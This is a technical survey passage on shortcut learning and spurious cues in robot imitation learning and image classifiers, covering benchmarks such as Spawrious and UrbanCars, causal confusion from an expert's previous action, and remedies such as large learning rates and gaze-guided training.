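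The error compounds when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. Each pull of an arm then multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, that result divides the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The odds therefore still double after a losing pull, so the model tends to repeat whatever it chose early on. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, it found the best arm once and spent the other two runs mostly on a wrong one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

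More demonstrations don't remove this bias. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done at that point, and training on the answer. A scripted expert can answer such queries easily, and researchers also use them to find out which inputs a policy should ignore. The bias is negligible when the learner's observations reveal what the expert knows. That information need not be visible when the policy acts. In most of the tasks by Cherepanov and colleagues, a decisive fact, such as a cube's colour, is visible and then leaves the camera's view, so a policy with memory can still recover it.

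The designer can check for privileged information by reversing the two-run test, keeping everything the learner observes the same and changing only information available to the expert. If the expert's action changes, the learner cannot reproduce it reliably.

Another solution is to restrict the expert. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) does this in the driving simulator CARLA, where the usual rule-based expert brakes for pedestrians outside the learner's camera view and knows the exact speed of every car. The modified expert ignores what the cameras cannot show and drives more cautiously where the learner would be uncertain, such as at night. With the same network and amount of data, the learner's driving score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, averaged over three training runs, while the expert's own score stayed the same. On short routes, the learner's gain was only about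 one point. Several aspects of the expert's driving changed at once, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing information the learner lacked.

Missing information also encouraged a shortcut in these experiments. The expert followed a detailed route, but the learner received only the next target point. When that point lay in an adjacent lane, the learner steered hard towards it and ignored obstacles.

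*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert knows from noise that neither expert nor learner observes. If a simulated gust pushes the arm for several time steps and the recording stores the resulting movement, each stored action is the expert's intention plus the push. Earlier states contain traces of the same gust, so behaviour cloning can learn to predict the push and reproduce it as if the expert had intended it. In a simulator, the designer can avoid this by storing the expert's command instead. For recordings that lack the command, Shao and colleagues separate the intention from the noise by using the history from before the current noise began.

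### What discarding failures does to the data

Designers usually discard demonstrations in which the expert failed. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) describes a planner that reads each object's true position and velocity. The researchers drop any episode in which the planner's first attempt fails, so that they can attribute later failures to the policy rather than to an impossible starting position. But discarding episodes also changes which scenes remain.

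If the cue affects only the image and the expert ignores it, success doesn't depend on the cue, so discarding failures leaves the agreement rate unchanged apart from chance. But discarding failures can still create an unplanned correlation. Suppose both bowls are placed at random either near the robot or far from it, and the arm cannot reach the far right. Every far scene with the instruction "right" then fails and is discarded. In the remaining data, the instruction is always "left" when the bowls are far, so distance has become a cue.

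With a cue that alters the physics, the agreement rate itself can change. If the expert succeeds in a share s₁ of the scenes where the cue agrees with the task and s₀ of those where it disagrees, the rate after discarding failures is

p′ = p s₁ / (p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀)

With p = 0.5, s₁ = 0.9 and s₀ = 0.6, the dataset has an agreement rate of 0.6, even though the designer thought the cue was random.

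Discarding failed attempts can remove much of the data. *SkillMimicGen* (2024) lists MimicGen's success rates on three versions of a task called Square, with progressively wider ranges of object placements, as 73.7%, 48.9% and 31.8%. More than two thirds of the attempts in the widest version are therefore discarded. *DreamVLA* (2026), which collects successful episodes from experts trained by reinforcement learning, notes that this filtering improves the quality of the demonstrations but changes their distribution.

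The designer can check whether filtering has biased the dataset by comparing the scenes before and after it. *MimicGen* divided the possible object placements into bins, counted the demonstrations in each and confirmed that some of its datasets were biased. *MESA* compared the frequency of each starting position before and after filtering and found deviations of at most about 15%. This suggests that filtering changed the overall distribution of positions only modestly, but the count pools all the tasks. If one task lost its scenes on the left and another lost its scenes on the right, the pooled count could look even while position indicated the task. The designer therefore needs to count combinations of instruction, position and cue, and to keep a record of the failed attempts. If the imbalance is too large, the designer can generate more of the missing combinations or discard every version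 of a scene when the expert fails in one.

Discarding selected demonstrations can also weaken a correlation. In the bookshelf experiment, *CUPID* (2025) estimated how each demonstration affected the trained policy's performance and filtered out harmful ones, which were horizontal pulls in front of the white background. The success rate rose from 44% to 84%. A competing method, which learned to tell failed states from successful ones, appeared to attribute failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

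### When several actions are correct

A robot can often grasp a bowl on either side of the rim, so the expert's recorded action may be only one of several good ones. If an experimenter scores a policy by how closely it matches the recording, a successful grasp on the other side counts as an error. A policy trained to minimise squared error may learn the average of two grasps and close the gripper between them. Liu and colleagues have their policies output a mixture of several probability distributions, which can represent alternative actions separately.

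The expert's choice between equally good actions can also depend on the cue. For example, a scripted expert might always grasp the side of the rim nearest the camera. If the camera angle is the cue, moving the camera changes the expert's grasp even though the old one would still work, and the trained policy's grasp may change in the same way. This is shortcut learning by Xing and colleagues' broad definition, but it doesn't make the robot fail.

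The designer can check whether the expert's choice depends on the cue by tabulating one against the other among scenes with the same task-relevant factors. A tie-breaking rule that ignores the cue removes the dependence. When evaluating the policy, the experimenter should judge whether it completed the task, as Cherepanov and colleagues do in tasks where the robot may collect a set of objects in any order. In small environments, an exact solver can list every optimal action, and the experimenter can accept any of them.

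### Checking a learned reward against the true one

Some robots learn what people want from corrections instead of demonstrations. In a simulator, the designer can write the true preference as a function and compare it with what the robot learned, position by position. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) used this approach in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* to study an ambiguity in corrections. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction.

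Ngui and colleagues instead replay the same robot motion while a person moves objects in the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the robot's motion stays the same, the explanation must involve the object that moved. From each sequence of changes, a network learns a cost that should fall from start to end. They compared the learned cost with the true one by measuring the squared difference in value, the agreement in ranking, and how well the network identified the high-cost region.

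In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the corrections moved only the robot, none of the networks learned that only the laptop mattered. All of them assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and cup had started. The laptop's position was the task-relevant factor, and the cup's position was a cue that agreed with it perfectly. Moving the laptop while leaving the cup in place provided counterexamples. One network then learned a cost that was close to the true one, even when the laptop was in a new position at test time. This network received each object's position relative to the gripper, so moving an object one way had the same effect on its input as moving the gripper the other way.

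Two other networks, which learned the relations between objects instead of being given them, assigned a high cost to too wide an area. A robot using either network might still have avoided the laptop, so a test of its behaviour alone could have missed the error. Both networks did better when the preference depended on an object's attributes. In a scene where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, they learned a cost close to zero for a closed cup. An earlier method, FERL, did not receive the cup's attributes and learned the same cost for open and closed cups.

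Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. They knew which object to move, whereas an ordinary user might move the laptop and cup together, which would leave the two as hard to tell apart as before.

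## Which cue does an image classifier learn when several predict the label?

Training an image classifier requires no expert policy, because the program that draws each picture can also label it. This makes it easy to build a training set in which several features each predict the label perfectly, and then test which of them a network has learned. Since the features are equally predictive, if the network learns some over others, the cause must be the network itself, its training, or the way the designer drew the features.

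### Pictures on the diagonal

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) named their version of this experiment after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people switch sorting rules. Suppose every picture shows an object with one of three colours, three shapes and three sizes. In training, label 1 always goes with the first colour, the first shape and the first size, label 2 with the second of each, and label 3 with the third. In a grid of all 27 combinations, the three that occur in training lie on the diagonal. The researchers don't treat any feature as the intended one, and they call all of them cues.

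The crossed test uses the rest of the grid. A small blue triangle might have the size that went with label 1, the shape that went with label 2 and the colour that went with label 3, so the network's answer shows which cue it followed. To turn such answers into a score, Scimeca and colleagues compute one accuracy per cue over the whole grid:

acc_k = (1 / L^K) · Σ Pr[ f(x) = i_k ]

Here K is the number of cues, L is the number of values each can take, i_k is the value of cue k in picture x, and the sum runs over all combinations. A network that always follows colour scores 1 for colour. It scores 1/L for each other cue, because that cue matches the colour in one of every L combinations.

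The researchers made their main dataset of nearly three million images by adding colour to simple shapes on a black background. The cues were colour, size, shape and orientation, with three values each. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, ten times each from different starting weights. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for every other cue, which is what the formula gives for a network that uses colour alone. ResNet20 also responded to size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the set of cues, size became the dominant cue.

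They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age, each with two values, all predicted the label. No cue dominated as colour had, but all three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three cues alone could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the training combinations. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, but they could also have taken a majority vote among the three cues, which would score 75% for each and still be right on every training combination.

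Scimeca and colleagues acknowledge that the design had precursors. One is DiagViB-6, a 2021 benchmark by Eulig and colleagues for testing vision models on shortcuts, which includes a similar condition called "zero generalization opportunities".

### Why colour comes first

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ordering by how complex each cue is. They trained ResNet20s of different widths to predict one cue at a time, and recorded how many parameters were needed to get the training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet20 had relied on the cues in this same order.

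The link between complexity and learning comes from an earlier theoretical result about networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability that such a network computes a function f is bounded roughly by

p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that describes f (a different K from the number of cues above), and a and b are constants. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. If many more settings of the weights use colour than use orientation, training is more likely to end at one that uses colour.

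The researchers checked this by taking networks that already relied on a known cue, shifting their weights by a random amount, and training them again on the diagonal pictures. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after a large shift, while those that had relied on size, shape or orientation gradually moved to colour as the shifts grew. Measured this way, colour again had the largest region and orientation the smallest, but shape ranked above size. The explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence is thin. Nobody can compute K(f), the number of parameters that one family of convolutional networks needs is a rough substitute for it, and the researchers ranked only four cues.

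A year earlier, in *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had found a way to predict the ordering before training. Each of their images contained one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with the shape and texture rotated at random. To test what a network represents, they froze its weights and trained a decoder, a single linear layer, to recover a feature from the network's activations. They did this first on networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest feature to recover, followed by shape and then texture. The decoder recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

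Networks were then trained on pictures in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly from the trained networks and shape much less well. When they were shape and texture, it recovered shape better than texture. In each pair, the same feature was easier to recover in AlexNet and in the larger ResNet-50, and it was also the easier one to recover in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, some layers held less information about the harder-to-recover feature after training than before, although that feature had predicted every label correctly.

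A decoder can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The crossed test of Scimeca and colleagues measures use directly. Colour ranked ahead of shape in both experiments, but their agreement can't be checked further because one had no texture cue and the other had no size cue.

The ordering also depends on how the designer draws each feature, so "colour beats shape" is a finding about particular sets of pictures. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used ten colours, textures and shapes modelled on those of Hermann and Lampinen, but with simpler shapes and textures and no random rotation. According to the paper, these changes probably make classification slightly easier but are unlikely to change the results much. A designer who went further, using large upright shapes in pale, similar colours,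 could perhaps reverse the order.

### Predictivity and availability

Which cue a network learns depends on each cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label (the agreement rate), and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The diagonal design makes the cues equally predictive, so only availability can make a difference. Studying how the two properties trade off requires setting them separately. In Coloured MNIST, colour is more predictive than shape and probably also easier to extract, so a network's reliance on colour can't show which property mattered.

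Hermann and Lampinen separated how easily a feature can be extracted from how well it predicts the label, using artificial strings of 32 bits instead of images. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, which requires an exclusive-or that no single linear layer can compute. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout, while the easy feature's agreement varied from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. After training a small network on 256 examples, they measured its reliance on each feature by testing it on data in which the other feature carried no information.

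When the easy feature barely predicted the label, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature agreed with the label more often, the network shifted toward it. At 80% agreement, the network already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one agreed with the label 90% of the time.

A network that follows the easy feature is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it followed the hard feature, but the easy feature is simpler to compute. If the two features err independently, they disagree in 26% of cases. The hard feature is right in 18% of all cases (0.9 × 0.2) and the easy one in 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so following the hard feature is correct in about 69% of disagreements.

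Easy cues don't always displace better ones. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used pictures in which one feature was perfectly predictive and a second matched it between 10% and 90% of the time. The decoder always recovered the perfect feature better after training than before. The second feature generally became harder to recover or stayed the same, and became slightly easier to recover only when the match reached 90%. One difference from the bit strings, where the hard feature was wrong in a tenth of the examples, is that the better feature here was always right, so a network could keep reducing its loss by learning it.

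### Dogs on the wrong background

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) aimed to make images more realistic than coloured shapes and bit strings while keeping the designer's control. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, to produce about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow.

A program fills in a prompt template with the breed, place, fur colour, pose and time of day. Fur colour, pose and time of day vary within each breed, which makes the dogs harder to classify by any single detail. The image generator sometimes leaves out the dog, so a second model writes a caption for each picture, and the program keeps only the pictures whose captions contain required keywords such as "dog".

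The filter removes empty landscapes, but a caption containing the word "dog" doesn't confirm the breed. The designer also has less control than in a simulator. Changing "jungle" to "snow" in the prompt can change the dog and the lighting too, so the two pictures are not a matched pair differing only in the cue.

The benchmark links breed and background in two ways. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. In the hard variant, for instance, bulldogs appear in the jungle, dachshunds on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in the desert. These pairings hold for 97% of the pictures in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures, divided equally among the breeds, have a beach background. At test time, every breed appears on another breed's background, so the bulldogs are on mountains and the dachshunds in snow.

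These training sets contain no strict counterexamples. The beach is uninformative, but no training picture shows a bulldog in the snow, so the rule "snow means labrador" is never wrong. A network could fit the training data perfectly by using the background wherever it is informative and the dog's appearance only on the beach, but it would then fail on every test picture.

The many-to-many version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. In the training data of its hard variant, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The background therefore only narrows the breed from four possibilities to two. This is the case of two sub-datasets with two equally likely values for each factor, in which the normalised mutual information is 0.5. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds, so a network that used the background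 to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose within it would be right on all the training data and wrong on every test picture.

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared ordinary training with five methods meant to resist spurious correlations. The scores below are for ResNet-50, and random guessing would score 25%.

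| Link between breed and background | Variant | Ordinary training | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Easy | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one | Medium | 76.6% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one | Hard | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| Many-to-many | Easy | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Many-to-many | Medium | 53.1% | 67.8% |
| Many-to-many | Hard | 58.7% | 68.9% |

On pictures with the training backgrounds, every method scored 98% or 99%. A network that used only the background would score lower. In the one-to-one version, it could only guess on the beach pictures, and would score about 94% if the two parts of the training data were equally large. The networks could therefore recognise many of the dogs by breed, but under ordinary training the misleading backgrounds still lowered their accuracy by some 15 to 45 percentage points. The errors also suggest that the networks relied on the background. In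 the hard one-to-one variant, the most common mistake was to label dachshunds, which stood in snow at test time, as labradors.

The scores don't follow the amount of information in the cue. With the two parts pooled, the background carries about 1.84 bits about the breed in the one-to-one version and only 1 bit in the many-to-many version, yet ordinary training did much worse on two of the three many-to-many variants. The beach pictures may explain part of this, because they force a network to tell all four breeds apart by appearance, whereas in the many-to-many training data it can tell a bulldog from a labrador by the background alone.

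The particular pairings matter too. Lynch and colleagues chose the variants by testing how well an ordinary classifier did on different combinations, and they offer no theory of why some are harder. Which variants are harder also depends on the network. With the smaller ResNet-18, ordinary training did worse on the hard many-to-many variant than on the medium one (47.0% against 51.4%), but with ResNet-50 the order was reversed. The ranking of the methods changed as well. The method with the best average on ResNet-18, 71.9%, fell to 70.2% on ResNet-50, no better than ordinary training. A single benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how a method will do with a different network or pairing.

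### Two cues at once

Most benchmarks of this period contained a single planted cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two cues. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a second object to the right, and a background. The classifier must say whether the car is an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. Urban cars usually appear in front of an alley or a crosswalk and next to something like a fire hydrant, while country cars usually appear on a forest or field road and next to something like a cow. The background and the second object each match the car's type 95% of the time, and they are independent of each other given that type.

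Both cues are therefore right in 90.25% of the training pictures, exactly one is wrong in 9.5%, and both are wrong in 0.25%. When the cues agree, they are right 99.7% of the time (90.25 out of 90.5). When they disagree, they don't help predict the label, because the background and the object are equally likely to be right. A network that used both cues could classify most pictures almost perfectly and would need information from the car only for the 9.5% where the cues disagree.

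Results from ordinary training fit this description. A ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on the training mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading and by 11.2 points when only the object was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69.2 points to about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A test that made only one cue misleading at a time would have missed most of this failure.

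Li and colleagues then tried methods designed to remove shortcuts. Group DRO, for example, groups the training data by label and cue, and minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. The experimenter has to choose which cues to label.

| Training method | Accuracy on training mixture | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
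| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

The last four columns give accuracy, followed by changes from that accuracy in percentage points. Labelling the background made the network much less sensitive to the background but more than doubled the damage done by a misleading object. Labelling the object had the reverse effect. Group DRO has to improve on urban cars with a country background, and in that group the object still agrees with the car 95% of the time. Relying on the object is therefore an easy way to do better on the group, which may explain why the network shifted from one cue to the other.

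Some methods try to work without shortcut labels by training a network briefly and treating what it learns first as the shortcut. On UrbanCars, these methods suppressed a different cue depending on when the first training stopped. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. A method called JTT, which uses the early network to find examples that need more weight, reduced reliance on the background when that network was trained for one pass and increased it when it was trained for two. The first-pass figures are also evidence about availability, since the network learned the background first even though the two cues were equally predictive.

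Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each known cue on images in which a program has altered that cue. It then combines the layers at test time. The method did well on both cues, but the designer must know in advance what the cues are and how to alter them.

The same researchers looked for the effect in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Training that reduced reliance on texture slightly increased the watermark's effect. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after the usual training and by 36 points after the texture-reducing training. ImageNet has about 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is about three pictures. The stronger effect, in which suppressing one cue doubles or triples reliance on another, comes from the constructed dataset.

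### Large learning rates

Scimeca and colleagues found nearly the same ordering of cues in every network and from every starting point, but later work found that the learning rate, the size of the step by which training adjusts the weights, makes a difference. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data with one easy cue and one harder feature that always gave the right label, using a range of learning rates up to the point where training broke down.

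Several of their datasets control availability in simple ways. In one, each picture contains two handwritten digits. The left digit determines the label, and the right digit is a cue that is brighter and so easier to pick up. In another, the label depends on whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and the cue is the same property of a shorter string. Counterexamples made up 2.5% of the training data in the two-digit set and in a version of Coloured MNIST without label noise, and 10% in the others built this way. At test time, the cue carried no information about the label.

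Across these datasets and several kinds of network, test accuracy rose with the learning rate. Raising it helped at least as much as the researchers' changes to batch size, momentum or other common settings. Their proposed explanation starts from the same observation as the early-stopping methods, that the network first learns the easy cue and so gets most examples right and the counterexamples wrong. They suggest that a large learning rate then makes the weights grow quickly, which makes the network's outputs more confident. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this growing confidence keeps raising the loss on the counterexamples, while the loss on the examples the network gets right is close to zero.

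A two-class example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the network follows the cue and scores its chosen class higher than the other by a margin m. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) on an example where the cue is right and ln(1 + e^m) on a counterexample. If 2.5% of the examples are counterexamples, they contribute about 10% of the total loss at a margin of 1 and about 95% at a margin of 5. At the larger margin, training behaves as if the dataset consisted mostly of counterexamples, and the network has to find a feature that classifies them correctly. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a network trained with a small learning rate can keep using the cue and memorise the counterexamples.

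In their experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training, which supports this account. They describe the account as far from a complete explanation and leave the case of several cues to future work. The mechanism also requires counterexamples to amplify. A diagonal training set has none, and neither does the one-to-one version of *Spawrious*, so a large learning rate could not help in this way on either.

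### Training the explanation

Another approach is to tell the network where to look. Explanation-guided training adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_class + λ · L_guide

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second term uses an annotation, here a mask showing which pixels belong to the object, and λ sets the strength of this guidance. Dembinsky and colleagues built the dataset described earlier, of clothing pictures with a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast, to test whether such guidance changes what a network relies on or only what its explanations look like.

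They compared four kinds of guidance. Two change the training pictures. Sufficiency adds pictures that contain only the object, and Uncertainty adds pictures without the object and trains the network to give no confident answer on them. The other two use a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive. Invariance penalises sensitivity to pixels outside the object, and Alignment rewards a map that matches the object's mask.

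Guidance helped mainly when the agreement rate was high and did little when it was 0.5. Sufficiency worked best, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points on the random-cue test. It helped most with the square and with strongly correlated backgrounds, because isolating the object removes both. It helped less with the colour cast, which tints the object too. The two methods that act on the saliency map gained at most 1.6 points on average.

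Those gains are probably slightly overstated. For each method, the researchers chose the value of λ that gave the highest accuracy on the random-cue test, then reported the gain on that same test. Choosing λ this way requires knowing the cue in advance.

The methods ranked differently when judged by the explanations. Invariance and Alignment raised the share of saliency that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised it only modestly. A developer who looked only at the saliency maps would have picked the methods that changed the network's behaviour least. In one case, with the coloured square at an agreement rate of 0.95, combining all four methods improved accuracy and shifted the explanations towards the object. But when the researchers altered pixels in the order of importance given by the explanations, the explanations predicted the network's responses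 less well than before. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the guidance had changed the explanations more than it had changed the network.

Their results also show that how well a cue predicts the label is, on its own, a poor guide to which cue a network learns. On pictures that contained only the cue or only the object, an unguided ResNet-18 was more accurate with the coloured square than with the object at all three agreement rates, even at 0.5. It was more accurate with backgrounds and colour casts than with the object only when the correlation was strong. However, this test could overstate how much a network relies on the square, because a network that always follows the object when one is present might still use the square when it appears alone. The random-cue test doesn't have this problem, and it also showed the networks relying more on the square than on the backgrounds.

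Like the older studies, these two recent ones found that an easily extracted cue can displace a feature that always predicts the label. Neither repeated the diagonal experiment, so the evidence for the ordering of colour, size, shape and texture still comes from the work of 2020 and 2021. Barsbey and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the training procedure as well as the cue, so comparisons between cues or networks should report the learning rate.

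## What does an imitator learn when it can see the expert's last action?

In imitation learning, an expert can create a cue by acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car's dashboard has a lamp that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. An engineer trains two policies by behaviour cloning on the same recordings, one with the dashboard in view and one with it covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake only when the lamp is on. The lamp is an effect of braking, but it also predicts braking in the recordings, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now.

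The robot's actions don't change the coloured backdrop in the two-bowl scene, but braking turns on the lamp. The lamp shows the expert's last action in the recordings and the policy's own last action once the policy is driving. A policy that relies on the lamp therefore never starts braking, because the lamp stays off until the policy brakes.

### Why copying scores well in training

A policy can often work out the last action without a lamp, for instance by comparing two successive video frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then presses the throttle. In a 100-frame recording, a policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only in the frame where the expert switches, so it is 99% accurate.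 It does equally well on held-out recordings of the same kind. When the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own braking and stays at the light even after it turns green.

In the recording, a policy that copies the expert's last action recovers from its mistake because the expert switches to the throttle and the policy sees the switch in the next frame. When the policy drives on its own, no expert makes that switch, so a single mistake lasts indefinitely.

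When the cue is the previous action, the agreement rate is the share of frames in which the expert repeats that action, and the counterexamples are the frames in which the expert switches. Recording at a higher frame rate makes counterexamples a smaller share of the data. At twice the frame rate, the wait at the light fills 200 frames instead of 100 but still has one switch, so the agreement rate rises from 99% to 99.5% even though the driving is the same.

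### The original and confounded tasks

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Each task had two versions. In the "confounded" version, the policy could see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in its input or, in the Atari games, as a white digit in the lower left of the screen. In the "original" version of MountainCar and Hopper, random noise replaced the extra number, so both policies had inputs of the same size. The original Atari images had no digit at all. (In de Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, the confounder is the previous state and action together, not the added number or digit.)

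The policies had identical architectures and learned from the same demonstrations. Policies given the original input approached the expert's returns as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that also saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Ordinary validation didn't reveal this problem, since all the policies reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower validation loss but collected less reward when it played.

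Statistics on the recordings could not identify the cue either. In confounded MountainCar, the two variables the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about its action, and the previous action carried 0.65 bits. A standard causal discovery method tests whether each variable still predicts the action once the previous state and action are known, and none of the three did to any real extent. In MountainCar, the previous state and action fully determine the current state, so even a genuine cause adds no information, and the test wrongly rules it out.

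### Training many policies and choosing one

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies for many possible sets of causes and then gather new evidence to choose among them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each observation by n variables. For Atari images, a separate network (a variational autoencoder) compresses each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number describing one aspect of the scene.
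2. Write a candidate set of causes as a list G of n ones and zeros, where 1 means that the expert uses the variable. There are 2ⁿ candidates, or about a billion for n = 30.
3. Train a single network for all of them. For each training example, draw G at random, set the excluded variables to zero, and give the network both the remaining variables and G itself. The network learns to predict the expert's action from whichever variables it receives.
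4. Choose G by reward or by asking the expert. With rewards, run the policy for one candidate through an episode and record its return. With an expert, find the states where the candidate policies disagree most, ask what the expert would do there, and score candidates by how well they predict the answers.
5. Fit a weight to each variable by linear regression on these scores, favour variables with good weights when drawing the next candidate, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable G.

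The policy for a candidate G is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where ⊙ multiplies X and G entry by entry. The regression makes the search manageable because it estimates only n weights instead of scoring 2ⁿ candidates separately.

The method found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes when it used rewards. It also found them by querying the expert, with far fewer queries than DAgger, a common algorithm that repeatedly asks the expert to label states the policy has visited. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

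The results in the Atari games were more mixed. Compressing the screen reduced performance somewhat even without the digit. Relative to that lower baseline, choosing by reward removed the damage from the digit in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Expert queries did not work in any of the three games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points. Unlike ordinary behaviour cloning, choosing by reward requires a reward and permission to run bad policies.

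De Haan and colleagues' method also needs variables that separate the cue from everything else. When they mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a fixed random rotation, the return fell from −137 to −145 with selection by reward and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) rejects this requirement, arguing that such a representation is almost impossible to learn without introducing biases. It assumes instead that each input always describes the same part of the observation.

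*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the start of each episode and needs no rewards or queries. The researchers tested it on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, after adding a coloured square that showed the last action. There is no last action at the first time step, so if the experimenter sets the starting state at random, the square's colour should be unrelated to that state. If a starting condition affects the expert's next few actions, the method discards any visual variable that has no statistical link to that condition. In CartPole, this worked almost as well as covering the square by hand. In Reacher, where the position of a red dot showed the forces on a two-jointed arm, the method did not match covering the dot by hand, probably because the network had not separated the dot cleanly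 from the rest of the image.

### More games, and human gaze

The white digit became a common test, and Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) extended it to 27 Atari games in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They gave the policy one frame at a time so that it could not infer the last action from motion. Their method, OREO, groups similar-looking parts of the screen and hides whole groups at random during training, which prevents the policy from depending on any one group. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, OREO raised the mean from 73.2% to 105.6%, but the median only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain in the mean.

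The score display in ordinary Pong also turned out to be a spurious cue, although nobody had added it. A policy trained with the display visible did poorly whether or not the display was there at test time, while one trained with it hidden did well in both cases. An original game can therefore contain its own shortcuts, and comparing it with the confounded version measures only the additional harm done by the digit.

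*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses where players look as a guide to what matters in the image. The team recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games, for a total of 1,160 minutes of play. The method turns the gaze points into a soft mask over each image and adds a second loss term that penalises the difference between this mask and the network's own map of activity. The policy doesn't need gaze data after training. The table shows average scores in five of the games.

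| Game | Behaviour cloning, no digit | Behaviour cloning, digit | GABRIL, no digit | GABRIL, digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 1,123 | 437 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 9,306 | 5,840 |
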